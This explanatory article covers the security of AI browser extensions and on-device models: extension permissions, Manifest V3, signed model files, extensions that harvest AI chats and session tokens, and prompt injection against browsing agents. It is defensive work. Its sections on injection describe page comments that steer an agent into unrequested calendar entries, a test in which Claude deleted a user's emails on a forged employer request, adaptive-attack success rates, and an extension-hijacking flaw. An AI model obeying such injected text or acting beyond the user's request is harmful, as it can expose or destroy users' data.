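# Security of AI browser extensions and edge AI models: allowlists, signed model hashes, remote disable and device attestation

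## What AI browser extensions and edge AI models are

A browser extension is a small program added to a web browser to change what it does, such as by blocking advertisements, filling in passwords or translating pages. An AI browser extension sends page content or prompts to a language model, or lets a model act in the browser. An edge model is an AI model that runs on or near the device its data comes from, such as a phone, laptop, factory controller or medical scanner, instead of in a remote data centre. The two overlap because some extensions run their model on the user's laptop.

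They also share a security problem because the software runs on a machine that its maker does not possess, close to data that matter to someone else. Organizations that depend on such software can choose from four controls. An allowlist is a list of the only items permitted to run. Digital signatures let a device check who vouched for a program or model file. Remote disable is a command or rule sent from elsewhere that stops installed software or a model from running. In device attestation, a device's hardware produces a signed report of the device's state, which a remote party checks.

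### The parts of an extension

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) reports that the store for Google's Chrome browser has up to 180,000 extensions and that a typical user has eight to twelve installed. Each extension is a bundle of ordinary web files, mostly HTML for layout and JavaScript for behaviour.

Chrome first reads the extension manifest, the file in which an extension declares its permissions and the sites it may read. Some permissions give the extension access to browser functions, such as bookmarks or the clipboard. Host permissions name the web addresses on which the extension may work, and a single pattern can cover every site. Chrome shows warnings for some of these declarations at installation. In Google's *Permissions*, a reference list, the "tabs" permission carries the warning "Read your browsing history", while "scripting", which lets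 an extension insert code into pages, carries none. An extension with "scripting" still needs a host permission for the page in question, and Google's *Declare permissions* lists host permissions among those that can trigger a warning. A tool that can summarize any page needs access to every page. Its user learns from the warning what the extension can access, but not where the text goes afterwards.

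A content script is JavaScript that the extension places inside a web page. It works on the DOM, the browser's live tree of everything on the page, so it can read and change text and form fields. Chrome keeps the script's variables separate from the page's, in what Google's *Content scripts* calls an isolated world. However, the script and the page share the DOM, so the script can read whatever the page's author writes there.

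The service worker is the extension's background program. It runs outside any page and can use every browser function that the extension's manifest declares. Chrome starts it in response to events, such as a new tab opening or a message from a content script, and stops it after a period of inactivity. In a typical AI browser extension, the content script collects the page's text, the service worker passes the text to a model, and a side panel shows the answer.

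The publisher ships all this as one package, a .crx file. Chrome identifies the extension by a 32-character ID derived from the publisher's public key (half of a key pair, explained below), and the ID stays the same across versions. Updates need no action from the user. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs one when the extension is idle. If events keep waking the extension's service worker, the update may have to wait until the browser restarts. Google's *Auto update* says the publisher must sign the new package with the same private key as the installed one. A user who approved version 1.0 therefore gets version 1.1 without approving it, unless the new version requests permissions that trigger another warning.

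### What Manifest V3 forbids

Google announced Chrome's third extension format, Manifest V3, in 2019 and scheduled the end of its predecessor for 2025. The new format replaced permanently running background pages with service workers. It also stopped most extensions from intercepting and rewriting network traffic with their own code. They now declare rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

The most important change here is the ban on remotely hosted code, which Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's own files. This includes JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for compiled programs) but not data. The ban is meant to let store reviewers see everything an extension can do before users get it. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* lets an extension fetch settings or images but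 not logic. To prevent workarounds, it also forbids extensions from building an interpreter to run fetched commands. It exempts two interfaces, one for debugging and one for scripts that users supply themselves, and relaxes the rule for code on pages isolated from the extension's privileges.

This rule is hard to apply to AI. A reviewer can read every line of an extension whose model sits on a server and still not know what it will do on a given page, because that depends on the model's reply. Model files raise a related problem. Google's *Extensions and AI* advises developers to download larger models after installation and notes that "models are not considered remote hosted code". Chrome's staff were less definite when a developer, A.S (2025), wanted to fetch model files of about 400 megabytes. In *Are we allowed to remotely fetch ".onnx" format files?*, Oliver Dunk replied that Chrome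 had not considered how the policy applied to that format. If the published guidance holds, the file that determines much of an extension's behaviour can arrive without having been in the package that Google reviews. Firefox is stricter, at least in a trial interface. Mozilla's *WebExtensions AI API* limits extensions to models from Mozilla's own collection or from approved organizations on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

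### Forwarding text, acting, and features built into the browser

The simplest AI browser extensions send text to a model and display its response, as when a user asks for a summary of a page. The model usually runs on a remote server. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited the ten most popular AI assistants of this kind and found that nine generated their answers on a server. Some contacted the server without the user having asked for anything.

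Other extensions let the model act. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension whose model can read a page and then click, type or fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains how such systems commonly work. Code around the model, called the harness, numbers every element of the page and passes the numbered text to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a click on element 1582, and the harness performs it. Some systems send a screenshot instead, and the model replies with coordinates. Because the click happens inside the user's own session, a bank or shop receives it as the user's click, so a bad click can do more harm than a bad summary, such as spending the user's money.

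Browsers now also have built-in AI features, which a list of permitted extensions does not cover because they are not installed as extensions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives shopping and restaurant bookings as examples of tasks the feature can complete. Although auto browse is built into Chrome, it relies on a model in the cloud, as Android Authority reported at its launch. Chrome can also supply a small model, Gemini Nano, that runs on the user's machine and that extensions can call. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) used Gemini Nano in a prototype extension to avoid downloading separate model weights, which are often larger than two gigabytes.

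An extension can fit several of these categories at once. The example in Hugging Face's *How to Use Transformers.js in a Chrome Extension* runs Gemma 4, an open model from Google, inside the service worker on the user's own computer. The model can open and close tabs, search the browsing history and highlight parts of a page, and the extension asks for access to every website. The model can work without sending page text off the computer, but the extension can still read and control as much of the browser as a tool that sends everything to a server.

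### Model files and the engines that run them

In guidance that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines edge AI by where inference, the use of a trained model on new data, happens. The definition does not require independence from the cloud, and many edge devices still rely on a server for new models and monitoring. Organizations choose edge AI because it responds faster, sends less data over the network, and keeps working when the connection fails. The Centre warns that edge AI does not automatically protect privacy, and that devices that are often offline get security fixes late.

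Edge models are stored and run differently from ordinary programs, which affects every control. A developer compiles an ordinary program into instructions that the processor executes. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that a model is usually a file that lists a series of mathematical operations together with the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A separate program, the inference engine, reads the file and does the arithmetic. A few engines serve most devices, and most of those are open source, so anyone who copies a model file can probably find an engine to run it. Anyone who can replace the file can change what the device does without changing any program code, so a check on the program alone will miss the swap.

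Small devices can rarely hold a model at full precision, so developers use quantization: storing weights with fewer bits. In the common method that Guyomard and colleagues describe, a weight *w* becomes a whole number

*q* = round(*w*/*s* + *z*),

where *s* is a scale, *z* is an offset, and any result outside the permitted range moves to the nearest end of it. The engine recovers an approximation as *s*(*q* − *z*). With *s* = 0.02 and *z* = 0, a weight of 0.537 becomes 27, and 27 comes back as 0.54. The saving is large. Gemini Nano, in the version that *The Cognitive Firewall* used, has 3.25 billion weights; at 32 bits each they would fill 13 gigabytes, at 8 bits 3.25, and at 4 bits about 1.6. Quantization hides nothing, because the file must include the scale and the offset for the engine to work.

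A model can reach a device in the same package as an app's code. It can also come with the operating system or the browser. For example, SafetyCore, the subject of Guyomard and colleagues' paper, is an Android system service that detects nudity in images so that Google's messaging app can blur them, and Chrome's component updater can deliver models. An app or extension can also download the weights separately after installation, as in the Gemma example. The delivery method determines who vouches for the file and when it changes. A model that is downloaded separately can change without an app update.

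### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who signed the data.

Suppose a model file contains just three weights: 5, 9 and 21. To compute a toy hash, the publisher adds them to get 35, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2. The publisher then signs the hash with its private key, 7, by raising 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. It sends the file with 29 attached as the signature. A device that knows the public key, 3, cubes 29 to get 24,389, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The device hashes the weights itself, gets 2 as well, and accepts the file. If someone changes the 9 to a 10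 in transit, the weights hash to 3 but the signature still gives 2, so the device rejects the file.

These numbers are far too small to protect anything. Swapping the 5 and the 9 leaves the toy hash unchanged, and anyone who factors 33 into 3 times 11 can work out the private key. Real systems use much larger keys and hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The example still shows why a hash alone is weaker than a signature. An attacker who can alter a file can also compute its new hash and put that next to the file, but can't produce a new signature without the private key.

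### Who might attack

How much any control is worth depends on the attacker, and five kinds recur:

- Someone who supplies content. This attacker writes a comment or an advertisement that the model will read, or places an object in front of a camera, and has no access to the device. The usual method against language models is prompt injection, text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model takes it for an instruction. Opportunities are plentiful: Iqbal cites a finding that third parties supply content on 92% of web pages.
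- A dishonest publisher, who may have bought an honest product. The Great Suspender, a popular extension, changed hands, and an update from the new developer contained malicious code, as Seetharam and colleagues recount.
- A thief of a publisher's account. In 2024, according to the same paper, attackers took over developers' accounts with targeted phishing emails and pushed malicious updates to existing users.
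- A person holding the device, who might be its owner, an employee or whoever finds it on a train. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* concedes that the browser cannot stop its own users from seeing a model's weights.
- Someone with root access, meaning full control of the device's operating system. Guyomard and colleagues point out that encrypting a model file does not stop this attacker, who can wait until the engine loads the model and copy it then.

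Holding a device does not always bring root access, and malicious software can gain root access from another continent.

### A clinic group

A hypothetical example makes the controls easier to compare. A clinic group owns 500 laptops, on which staff read patient records in a web browser. It has approved one AI browser extension, which sends the text of the open record to its publisher's server and returns a summary. The group also owns 60 handheld scanners, each running an image model that marks areas a clinician should look at again. Nurses take the scanners on home visits, and the scanners are often offline for days.

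The group's administrators control the laptops, which are mostly online and exposed to any update the publisher releases. The scanners change little from month to month, but a nurse can lose one while travelling.

An allowlist specifies which extensions and models may run, and signatures are used to check that their bytes are the right ones. Remote disable is a way to stop an extension or model, but it may well not work on a scanner in a house without a signal. Device attestation provides evidence of the device's state.

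## AI browser extensions that take their users' data

Security researchers apply the word "malicious" to at least four kinds of extension. Some exist to steal data and offer a feature or two only to look legitimate. Some impersonate a known product and work as it does, but also take data. Others are harmless at first and start taking data after an update. The fourth kind are lawful products that collect more data than their users expect.

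The difference affects which controls work. A reviewer who reads a package before approving it has a fair chance of spotting an extension built to steal data, but can't detect malicious code that a later update adds. When a lawful product collects too much, its code may match its privacy policy exactly, and the problem is that nobody read the policy. One extension can also belong to several kinds. In most of the cases below, the extension sends data out by the same route as a legitimate assistant, from content script to service worker to server. Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict the data an extension may send.

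### The Palo Alto Networks study

Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 Chrome extensions that had AI-related words in their names or descriptions and came out between 1 January and 15 September 2025. They found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported. They added 187 from earlier disclosures and, from the combined 341, picked 29 AI-themed extensions for close study.

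They relied on four groups of signals. From the store's records they took the publisher's history, the extension's age, vague descriptions, and user numbers that were very low or jumped suddenly. In the code they looked for deliberate scrambling (obfuscation), powerful browser functions, and attempts to fetch code from outside. On the network they watched for contact with newly registered or disreputable domains, and for regular check-ins with a server that could issue commands. In the browser they watched for behavior such as rewriting pages, redirecting the user or sending out passwords. Most of these signals can be innocent, since many honest extensions are new, have few users and ship code that is hard to read, so people weighed the signals together and made the final decision.

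An extension named Perplexity Search used what the researchers call prompt hijacking. It borrowed the name of Perplexity, an AI search company. Chrome lets extensions change the address bar's search engine, and Perplexity's official extension uses this setting legitimately. The impostor used it to send users' questions to a different server, which recorded them and immediately redirected the browser to the real Perplexity site. Users got the expected answer and had no reason to suspect anything. Thieves have long captured search terms this way, but people tell an AI much more than they type into a search box. The method also works without reading any web page.

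An impostor of the DeepSeek chatbot, with about 350 installations, combined two of the four kinds. DomainTools reported in May 2025 that the extension passed questions to the real DeepSeek service while also contacting a malicious server. Seetharam and colleagues later found that versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 were clean and that the malicious server's address appeared in version 3.0.1. The publisher had also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, which hid the important changes among thousands of meaningless ones. A sister extension that posed as the AI agent Manus stayed in the store for about three months.

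Some of the extensions were designed to earn commissions rather than collect data. One posed as the photo editor Photoroom and opened a page as soon as it was installed, with a false message that the user's version of Chrome was too old or otherwise unsuitable. A button offered a different browser, and the publisher earned a commission each time a user installed it. At least 68 similar extensions belonged to the same campaign.

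Dividing the study's 154 by 5,551 gives 2.8%, but this is not an estimate of the share of AI extensions that are malicious. The researchers give no error rate for their manual review, so nobody can tell how many they missed, and their keyword search was loose enough to include a Pokémon cursor theme. The AI-themed group is small and its size is slightly uncertain. The abstract includes the 29 in the 341, the body includes them in the 154, and the paper's list has 30 entries. Other researchers had already disclosed 18 of those 30, leaving 12 new ones, some with hardly any users.

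The list also includes hijacked products as well as purpose-built fakes. Ten entries come from an investigation of the Cyberhaven compromise, in which attackers used a security company's own extension against its users. One of the ten is version 2.13.0 of TinaMind, an ordinary AI assistant. The audit described later in this section tested version 2.14.2 and found it more restrained than most, so it makes more sense to apply the label "malicious" to individual versions than to whole products.

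### Copying conversations at scale

The study is good evidence of how the theft works, but not of how many people it affects. Individual disclosures are better sources for that, and they involve far larger numbers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company Secure Annex coined the term "prompt poaching" for using an extension to copy people's conversations with AI chatbots.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two browser extensions that impersonated the company AITOPIA's AI sidebar, one with over 600,000 users and the other with over 300,000. Both were working copies of AITOPIA's extension with a data collector added. When the user visited ChatGPT or DeepSeek, the collector copied the conversation from the page and saved it on the user's machine. Every 30 minutes it uploaded the saved conversations and the addresses of all open tabs. Addresses alone can reveal search terms,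 the names of internal company sites and sometimes login details. When a user uninstalled one impostor, it opened a tab promoting the other.

The impostors asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", but that description was false. They began collecting data only after the user agreed. OX Security does not report how many people agreed, so the number who had conversations taken is unknown and presumably below 900,000. The company reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, when the more popular one carried the store's "Featured" badge. Both were still available when OX Security published its findings. They were gone from the store by 27 January 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), but delisting does not by itself remove installed copies.

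Urban VPN Proxy is a VPN extension rather than an AI extension. It routes users' internet traffic through another server, and it had over six million Chrome users when the security company Koi examined it. On 9 July 2025 the publisher released version 5.5.0, which copied users' conversations on ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Existing users received it as an automatic update. The copying continued whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, which brought the total to over eight million users on Chrome and Microsoft Edge. OECD's *Urban VPN Chrome Extension Secretly Harvests Millions of AI Chatbot Conversations* (2025) recorded the case as an AI incident that December.

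The extensions impersonating AITOPIA read the page after it had rendered. Urban VPN's code instead inserted a script into the page's own environment, outside the isolated world where content scripts normally run. The script replaced the functions that the page uses to exchange data with its server, so every question and answer passed through Urban VPN's code before the browser displayed it.

Urban VPN is hard to classify because its publisher had disclosed some of this. The setup prompt mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the monitoring as protection. In its privacy policy, the publisher said it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and named BiScience, an affiliated data broker, as a recipient of browsing data. In the store listing, however, it declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before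 July 2025 never saw the new prompt. That users had accepted the terms is a weak defence when those terms changed after installation and the listing contradicted them. Google's store policy also forbids transferring user data to data brokers.

Urban VPN Proxy also carried the "Featured" badge. Since Google says its staff review each extension before awarding the badge, Koi concludes that the reviewers either missed the collection code or saw nothing wrong with it. They may instead have reviewed a version from before July 2025, and the extension kept its badge after the update. In any of these cases, the badge is not good evidence about the version a user is running today.

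### Why a session token is worth more than a transcript

In January 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX found 16 malicious extensions, 15 for Chrome and one for Edge. The extensions posed as tools for getting more out of ChatGPT but took session tokens, according to Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts*. Together they had only about 900 downloads, though one had "featured" status.

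When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that the browser attaches to later requests so that the person doesn't have to sign in each time. The site treats anyone who presents the token as that person. In all but one of the variants, one script copied the token from the ChatGPT page's outgoing requests, and a second script sent it to a remote server.

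A stolen transcript contains what the user typed and read while the extension was running. With a stolen token, the thief can open the account from another computer and read the whole stored history, including conversations from before the extension was installed. If the user has connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, Slack or GitHub, the thief can reach data there as well. The thief doesn't need a password or a second login code, because the user has already supplied both. Uninstalling the extension stops it from copying transcripts, but a stolen token still works until it expires or the service revokes it.

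Natalie Zargarov, who wrote LayerX's report, called 900 downloads a "drop in the bucket" and said the company published early to stop the campaign before it grew. The damage per victim could still be much worse than in the AITOPIA case. The published account has no example of the operator using a token.

### Cases from the middle and second half of 2026

The pattern continued through 2026, often in extensions that worked as described. In June, researchers disclosed two Chrome ad blockers that blocked ads but also captured users' conversations on eight AI platforms. Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users* puts the number of affected users at about 90,000.

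In July, a researcher analyzed Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, an extension with about 100,000 users that rewrites people's prompts to get better answers. According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026), it copied every message and reply on nine AI services to the company's server, even when the user did not use the optimizer. One of the nine was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies use for internal work. Users had no setting to turn the copying off, and a configuration file switched the consent flags back on at every start. The extension encrypted the data, but the company's server issued the key, so the company could read it. The publisher had declared in the store that it collected no user data, and the product description, which Chromeboard reproduces, calls the extension a "transparent prompt optimizer".

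Fake Perplexity extensions also returned. In early July, Tokarz (2026) reported in *Chrome kapituluje przed fałszywym AI. Złośliwe wtyczki szpiegują użytkowników* that a fake AI extension had got past Google's store and spied on its users. It appears to be the extension described in Tom's Guide's *A fake Perplexity AI Chrome extension was secretly tracking browser searches*. Seetharam and colleagues had documented much the same trick a year earlier.

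Malicious extensions also target passwords and cryptocurrency. In August, Zanki (2026) described one such campaign in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, and TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) covers the same campaign. Nothing ties it to AI in particular, but an extension that can read a chat can often read a bank page as well.

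### What ordinary assistants send

Vekaria and colleagues tested ten popular assistants that were not built to steal data: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, Wiseone, TinaMind and Copilot. Each had between 30,000 and four million installations. The journalist Claburn pointed out that, despite their names, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot have no connection to OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. The version of the audit published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 covers nine assistants and omits Wiseone.

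The researchers routed a laptop's traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. With each assistant, they visited 20 websites, ten public and ten that required a login, such as a health portal, an email account and a tax site. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then answer a question about it. They used their own accounts for all 200 experiments.

Harpa sent the full page in all 20 cases. Merlin was the only one that also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's refund page. Several assistants sent medical records and students' grades to their makers' servers and then answered questions about them. Perplexity sent only the page's address, and its server fetched the page. That server wasn't logged in as the user, so it could not access private pages. Wiseone asked for the user's consent on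 each new site.

Some extensions sent data to other companies. Merlin sent the user's exact questions to Google Analytics, which measures how people use websites and apps. Sider and Merlin also sent it user identifiers. TinaMind sent user and chat identifiers to a related Google address, which lets Google link them to the person's activity on its other services. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, an analytics company.

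None of the ten assistants monitored scrolling, clicks or navigation in the background. They collected data only when the user used them, except that some, such as Sider and Copilot, also produced an answer automatically whenever the user ran a web search. In this respect, even the assistant that collected the most data differs from Urban VPN Proxy.

To test which assistants profiled their users, the researchers posed as a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked horses. They revealed these facts by searching, browsing, or having pages summarized. Then they asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?", first in the same tab and then in a new one. They ran each test three times and took the majority answer. ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider picked up all five attributes (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) from searches and used them in a new tab.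 Harpa used them only in the same tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no clear sign of profiling.

The evidence for profiling from browsing alone is much weaker. Sider and Monica answered "yes" to the questions about age and horses after the browsing test, but they gave the same answers in the control test, where the researchers had revealed nothing. The researchers suspect these assistants inferred the answers from the questions themselves.

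Vekaria and colleagues call the collection of health records a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That seems too strong, because HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and the businesses that handle records for them, and generally doesn't apply to an assistant that a patient installs at home. It does apply to a clinic whose staff use the same assistant on patients' records, as staff at the clinic group with 500 laptops do.

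The audit was limited to one website per category and a single invented person, and the researchers could see what data left the browser but not what happened to it on the server.

### Where function ends and theft begins

Supersonic AI, an email assistant for Gmail and Outlook, is the hardest case to judge in the Palo Alto Networks study. It had 26 users and a perfect rating that the researchers thought might be artificial. When the user clicked "Generate reply", it sent the email thread to a server. It also sent any message the user opened, to summarize it. In a test, opening an email sent the LinkedIn verification code in it to the server. Seetharam and colleagues treat both transfers as theft.

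But a model on a server needs the text of an email to draft a reply. The server's web address contained the product's name, which suggests that it belonged to the maker, and the store listing offered both replies and summaries. Only one of 97 security scanners flagged the address. The researchers take this as evidence that the scanners catch little, but an honest small company would have produced the same result. The paper shows that the maker of such a tool could read every message its users open, including verification codes, but it does not establish what the server did with the messages, which would settle the question.

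Four questions help to distinguish an extension that sends data in order to work from one that steals it. Did the publisher tell users, in a place they would see before installing, what data would leave the browser and who would receive it? Could the feature have worked without the transfer? What does the publisher keep afterwards, and with whom does it share the data? Does data leave the browser without a request from the user?

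None of the four tests is enough alone. Urban VPN's publisher disclosed the collection, but deep in a policy. The genuine AITOPIA extension keeps users' chats on its servers, but its policy says so, and OX Security accepts this as legitimate. Automatic summaries need to send messages without a click. Necessity is the most useful test, but what an extension needs depends on its design. With Perplexity's method, an assistant can summarize a public page without taking it from the user's browser, but it can't draft a reply to a private email. A model on the user's own machine could draft one, though perhaps less well.

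| Case | What the publisher disclosed | Did the feature need it? | Sent without a request? | Known use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic AI | Replies and summaries; destination not established | Yes, with a model on a server | Summaries yes, replies no | Unknown |
| AITOPIA impostors | "Anonymous" analytics, falsely | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Urban VPN Proxy | The policy admitted it, the store listing contradicted it | No | Yes | Marketing analytics |
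| Perplexity Search | No disclosure reported | No | No, the user's question set it off | Server recorded the question |
| ChatGPT token extensions | No disclosure reported | No | Yes | Operator could open accounts |
| SecondBrain | "No data collected" | Only for prompts the user wanted improved | Yes | Company could read the copies |
| Merlin | Identity and location, but not page content | Page text yes, form entries no | No | Questions also went to Google Analytics |

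A data transfer can reasonably be called theft if the feature doesn't need it and the publisher hid or misdescribed it, whatever the other answers are. The AITOPIA impostors, Perplexity Search and the token extensions all meet both conditions. So do Urban VPN Proxy and, if the reported analysis is right, SecondBrain, although both have an identifiable company behind them. Supersonic AI doesn't meet them on the published evidence, but its automatic transfer of every opened message is still a good reason to keep it away from confidential mail.

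Merlin falls in between. It acted on request and needed the page, but it did not need a social security number to summarize a tax form. Its disclosure was also incomplete. According to the audit's table, only three of the ten extensions (Sider, Harpa and Wiseone) declared in the store that they collected website content. Harpa's listing was inconsistent, since it also included a statement that the company does not collect user data.

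The clinic group can check most of this for its own summarizing extension. It can set up a test laptop with an invented patient, capture the traffic as the auditors did, and see whether the extension sends anything before a member of staff asks for a summary, whether it sends form entries along with the patient record, and whether any data goes to a company that the publisher hasn't named. It can't see whether or how long the publisher keeps the data, so for that it has to rely on a contract with the publisher and any inspection rights the contract includes. The results also apply only to the version tested.

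## Honest AI extensions misled by web pages and other extensions

The clinic group's summarizing extension could pass all of the group's tests and still work against the staff who use it. Even if the publisher is honest, the package has a valid signature, and the data goes only where the contract allows, the model's output depends on the text it processes, and outsiders write much of that text. Other extensions in the same browser can also interfere with the summarizer.

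### How text on a page becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with script injection, an older attack in which someone puts code into another party's web page, for instance by posting it as a comment on a carelessly built site. Websites can reliably defend against script injection because code has a fixed syntax. The site can replace the characters that would start a script, so the browser displays the comment instead of running it. If a script does get through, the browser normally stops it from reading other sites.

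A language model has no syntax that separates instructions from data. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text as one sequence. Developers can label the page's text and train the model to treat it as information only, but following the label is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code doesn't block injected sentences, because they are data rather than code. The browser's barriers between sites offer little protection, because an assistant that can act may have access to the user's other tabs.

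In a harmless example, a man reading a gardening site asks his AI browser extension to summarize an article about tomatoes. A visitor's comment under the article, addressed to AI assistants, claims that the reader also wants a watering reminder in his calendar. The content script collects the article and comments together, and the service worker sends them to the model with the man's request. The model treats the comment as part of the request and replies with an action to open the calendar. The harness opens it in a new tab, where the man is already signed in, and the model fills in and saves the event over the next few steps. The calendar service receives what looks like an ordinary entry from the man. He gets his summary, but also a reminder he didn't ask for.

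No code from the comment ran, and nobody altered the extension. The same steps, applied to an inbox instead of the calendar, could forward private messages to a stranger.

### What the makers measured

*Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) gave the first figures for Anthropic's Chrome extension. Testers ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email and asked for mail to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Anthropic's model Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The testers also tried four types of browser-specific attack, using, for example, invisible form fields and text in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

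That November, Anthropic reported results against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's current safety guide lists an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, on an internal test that also combines known techniques. The Decoder, citing the system card (the document in which a laboratory publishes its tests of a model), reports that no attack worked against Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result but doesn't prove immunity, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

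Anthropic has since retired the evaluation it developed for the pilot, because none of its attacks worked on the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports results on a harder set of attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Without additional safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5, the best Opus model of late 2025, and 3.8% succeeded against Opus 5. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considers low-severity. The announcement doesn't give the number of scenarios or attempts.

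Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 explains how the company now tests browser use. Its testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer ones, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the model under test. The system card also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

### What happens when the attacker can adapt

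In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much adaptation matters. The team comes from two universities and Perplexity, which has its own AI browser. They built 32,187 test pages around injections found in pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. People do plant injections on real websites, but most are weak. When the researchers replayed them unchanged on 1,024 tasks, they succeeded on at most 4% against any of seven models.

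The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each injection after every failure, based on the model's response, for up to 64 attempts per task.

| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to make the model act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
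| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Sonnet 5 with its current safeguards, while Chen and colleagues report successful attacks on 31% of tasks. These results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues ran the models in a sandbox without the safeguards of a finished product, and counted a task as lost if any of 64 attempts worked. Their attacker could also watch the model fail and try again, which someone who posts a comment on a website usually can't do. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to ordinary users, but it is better evidence than Anthropic's zero of how the model alone would hold up against a patient attacker who can practice on a copy of it.

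The last two columns matter to the clinic group because its extension only writes summaries and can't click or send anything. Every model in the test was easier to trick into a wrong answer than into a wrong action. A referral letter from outside could contain text that makes the model leave an allergy out of the summary, and no control on actions would catch the omission.

Repeated attempts also raise the attack success rates that makers themselves report. VentureBeat describes a test from the system card for Opus 4.6 in which the model controlled a whole screen, not just a browser. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten would have been enough to pass 80%, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others. An attacker can also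 get many attempts by writing to many people. As Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every assistant that summarizes them. At a success rate of 0.3%, the attack would work on about three of a thousand assistants.

Comparisons of models from different companies are rare. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and screen control but not browsers specifically. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against that model, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most models from other companies.

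### Interference from other extensions

Attackers can also mislead an AI extension through another extension in the same browser, without planting text on a web page. In May 2026 LayerX disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension that it called ClaudeBleed. According to LayerX, any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could make Claude carry out its instructions. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* attributes this to Claude's extension trusting commands based on where they came from, without checking whose code had issued them. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers could extract files and emails and erase the evidence.

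Chrome's permission warnings do little against a flaw like this, because a harmless-looking extension can use the permissions of a more powerful one. Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew of the problem and would fix it in the next version. LayerX called the resulting fix partial and said attackers could still exploit the flaw.

Another extension can also change what passes between the user and an assistant. Some extensions in Google's store already do this crudely. Chat AI for Chrome, which Seetharam and colleagues examined, promised AI answers in the address bar but sent the questions through its own site to Yahoo. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a much subtler extension to test whether programmers would notice.

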